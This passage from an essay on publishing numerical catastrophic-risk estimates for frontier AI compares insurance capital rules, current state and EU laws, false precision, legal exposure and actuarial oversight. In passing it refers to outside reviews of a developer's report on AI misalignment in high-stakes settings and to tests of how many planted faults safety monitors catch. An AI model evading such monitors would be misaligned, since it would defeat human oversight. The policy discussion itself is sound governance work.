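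Solvency II's 1-in-200-year standard would require no reserve against a catastrophe with a yearly chance of 0.05%. Such a catastrophe happens in one year in 2,000, so the loss at the 99.5th percentile is zero. The average over the worst 1% of futures, which Wilkie and colleagues preferred, would at least reflect the risk, because one in twenty of those futures contains the catastrophe.

An insurer with a large enough reserve can pay the pensions it promised, and its customers are no worse off. Even a huge reserve would not let an AI developer make up for a catastrophe, because no payment restores a million lives and the company might not survive to pay anyone. Most of the victims would also never have agreed to the risk. A developer can hold money for smaller accidents, such as one of its AI agents breaking into a computer system, but it has to make catastrophes less likely by delaying a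 model, restricting access or improving safeguards.

### What current rules require

None of the main rules requires a developer to publish a range.

| Rule | What developers provide | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Estimates of probability and severity, in numbers or words | Independent experts when required |
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | Developers describe their own use of third parties |
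| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A safety framework | Developers describe their own use of third parties |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | A safety framework and machine-readable summaries of risk assessments | Annual independent audit from 2028 |

The EU Code comes closest. It is a voluntary way to meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act for the most advanced models, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu by the experts who chaired the drafting of its safety chapter. CSET, Lohn's research centre at Georgetown, explains that developers model how a harm might come about, use those models to design tests, and feed the results into estimates of how likely and severe each risk is.

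AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* calls this a major advance and describes the estimates as quantified, but the Code accepts a qualitative score such as "moderate" as well as a probability distribution. The Code also calls for a safety margin that reflects uncertainty about the risk and the safeguards. A developer could provide this margin by using an upper percentile. Signatories send the full report to the EU's AI Office, so a company could give regulators a distribution while the public sees only a summary.

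Illinois has the strongest outside check. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* contrasts the state's compulsory audit with the California and New York laws, under which developers only describe how they use third parties. Akerman, another law firm, wrote before the Illinois bill became law that neither California nor New York had a clear way to verify that developers follow their own frameworks. The Illinois auditor may have no financial interest in the developer beyond its fee, which can't depend on the audit's result, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

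Two law firms describe the scope of the audit differently. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, auditors examine the models' risks and safeguards under generally accepted auditing standards. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), they check compliance with the law and the internal controls that support it. On Skadden's reading, a developer could pass with a badly wrong estimate if it had followed its published procedure.

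The summaries must also be machine-readable, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says should make developers' claims easier to verify. If developers published dated ranges in that format, outsiders could automatically track how often the estimates changed and by how much. They would have very little to compare if the summaries gave only a label such as "low".

Independent assessments of the frameworks have found large gaps. AI Frontiers observed that Anthropic's policy did not manage cyberattack risk comprehensively or address manipulation, while Meta's left out loss of control. In late 2025 SaferAI scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from other dangerous industries, with scores from 8% to 35%. Almost none of the companies defined in numbers how much risk they would tolerate, and without such a limit a company can't judge whether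 the risk shown by a distribution is acceptable. Several have since revised their frameworks, so the scores are dated.

### False precision and ranges too wide to be wrong

A figure such as 0.0004% suggests knowledge that nobody has, because the lower end of the worked example depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of three invented curves. A developer could instead write "below 0.001%" and round the mean to one significant figure. Rounding won't help if the inputs are guesses, so the report should also show how strong the evidence for each input is.

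Resources' *How Certain Is That Environmental Risk Estimate* describes risk as a product of six elements, including the size of the exposed population and the response to a given dose. It grades how well each is understood, from "extreme certainty" to "extreme uncertainty", and says the grades are arbitrary. In an AI report, such grades would help readers distinguish a range for the unstopped share based on hundreds of tests from a range for the added danger based on a conversation among staff.

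Verbal ratings also involve guesswork. Someone who concludes that expected harm is "low" from "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated" has informally multiplied the two in a way nobody else can check. Numbers make a bad assumption easier to find, but they also make it easier to quote the result without the assumption, which is a real problem when journalists and politicians have room for only one figure.

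The opposite complaint is that ranges that honestly reflect the uncertainty would be too wide to be useful. In the example, the top of the range is almost 500 times the bottom under independence and 30,000 times under full dependence. No event could show that such a range was wrong. The range could still affect a decision, because the mean and the chance of exceeding a limit depend on how probability is distributed within it. But a company could also widen its range to avoid blame for a wrong estimate.

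Short-term predictions would make that harder. With each report, a developer could publish 20 ranges for things it will know before the next one, such as how many planted faults its monitors will catch or how many past incidents a search of old logs will find. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that Anthropic plans a report every three to six months, which would give 40 to 80 predictions a year. If a developer's 90% ranges were accurate, about 54 out of 60 would contain the result. If only 30 did, the developer would have a hard time defending its confidence about catastrophe, though good results would not prove its catastrophe estimate right.

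### Legal exposure and commercial interest

Lawyers may advise a developer never to publish a risk number, because a plaintiff could read it aloud in court. The concern has some basis. In 2000 the economist Kip Viscusi reported that mock jurors punished a company more severely if it had weighed the cost of a safety measure against the lives it would save. A developer that estimated a 0.2% risk and released its model anyway could look worse to a jury than one that never estimated the risk.

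Leaving out numerical estimates protects developers less than it may seem to, because they already disclose the danger in words. In its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Risk factors take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). After a disaster, the company couldn't plausibly argue that it had never considered the possibility.

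California's law penalises materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. An estimate published with its range and assumptions seems easier to defend on those grounds than an unexplained "very low". The law also holds large developers to their own published frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise little. Mowshowitz asked whether Anthropic had replaced firm commitments with softer ones to avoid violating the California and New York laws. Developers could put their limits in the framework and their estimates in the risk report, so that an estimate that later proves wrong wouldn't by itself violate the framework.

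Commercial interest is harder to deal with, because a company can bias a probability distribution as easily as a verbal rating. It can choose optimistic experts, assume independence, or leave out an awkward scenario. It can also change the test. In August, Anthropic changed its threshold for novel weapons from AI that can "significantly help" attackers to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The Next Web reported that Anthropic thought its models might already provide significant help but did not meet the new definition. Anthropic may have had good technical reasons for the change, but estimates of the yearly chance of a defined attack would have stayed comparable before and after it.

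Outside review is the obvious remedy, but its value depends on what reviewers can see and publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, though it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. Two weeks later, METR published its review of the automated research section under better terms. METR had seen extensive private data for that review, Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose whether its findings depended on anything redacted.

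A review can also improve the estimate. After its review of the February report, METR (2026) issued an updated version in May that anticipated changes by Anthropic, and publicly explained how the two versions differed. For a report with ranges, reviewers should write down their own mean and range before they see the developer's. The report could then print both.

### Safeguards from actuarial practice

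Actuaries also work for companies that would benefit from optimistic numbers. In Britain, technical standards require them to explain their material assumptions and the uncertainty in their results, and a professional body can discipline those who break its rules. Employees who estimate catastrophic risk at an AI company usually have no comparable licence that they could lose. Wilkie published his equations and parameters, which allowed Huber and others to find weaknesses in them.

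An insurer that wants to use its own simulation model under Solvency II needs its supervisor's approval. People independent of the model's builders must validate it, and the insurer must compare its results with experience. The insurer must also pass a "use test" by showing that it relies on the model to run the business. For an AI developer, passing this test would mean showing that staff calculated the distribution in its risk report before the company made a decision, such as how widely to deploy a model, and that the distribution influenced that decision.

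These safeguards were partly a response to past failures. Equitable Life, a British insurer that had sold large numbers of pension guarantees, closed to new customers in December 2000 after losing a court case over them. From 1991 to 1997, its chief executive, Roy Ranson, was also its appointed actuary, the person responsible for warning the board and the regulator about its finances. A government review later criticised how the actuarial profession oversaw itself, and in 2006 an independent regulator took over setting technical standards. An AI developer can at least avoid combining roles in this way by having different people sign the risk estimate and decide when to release the model.
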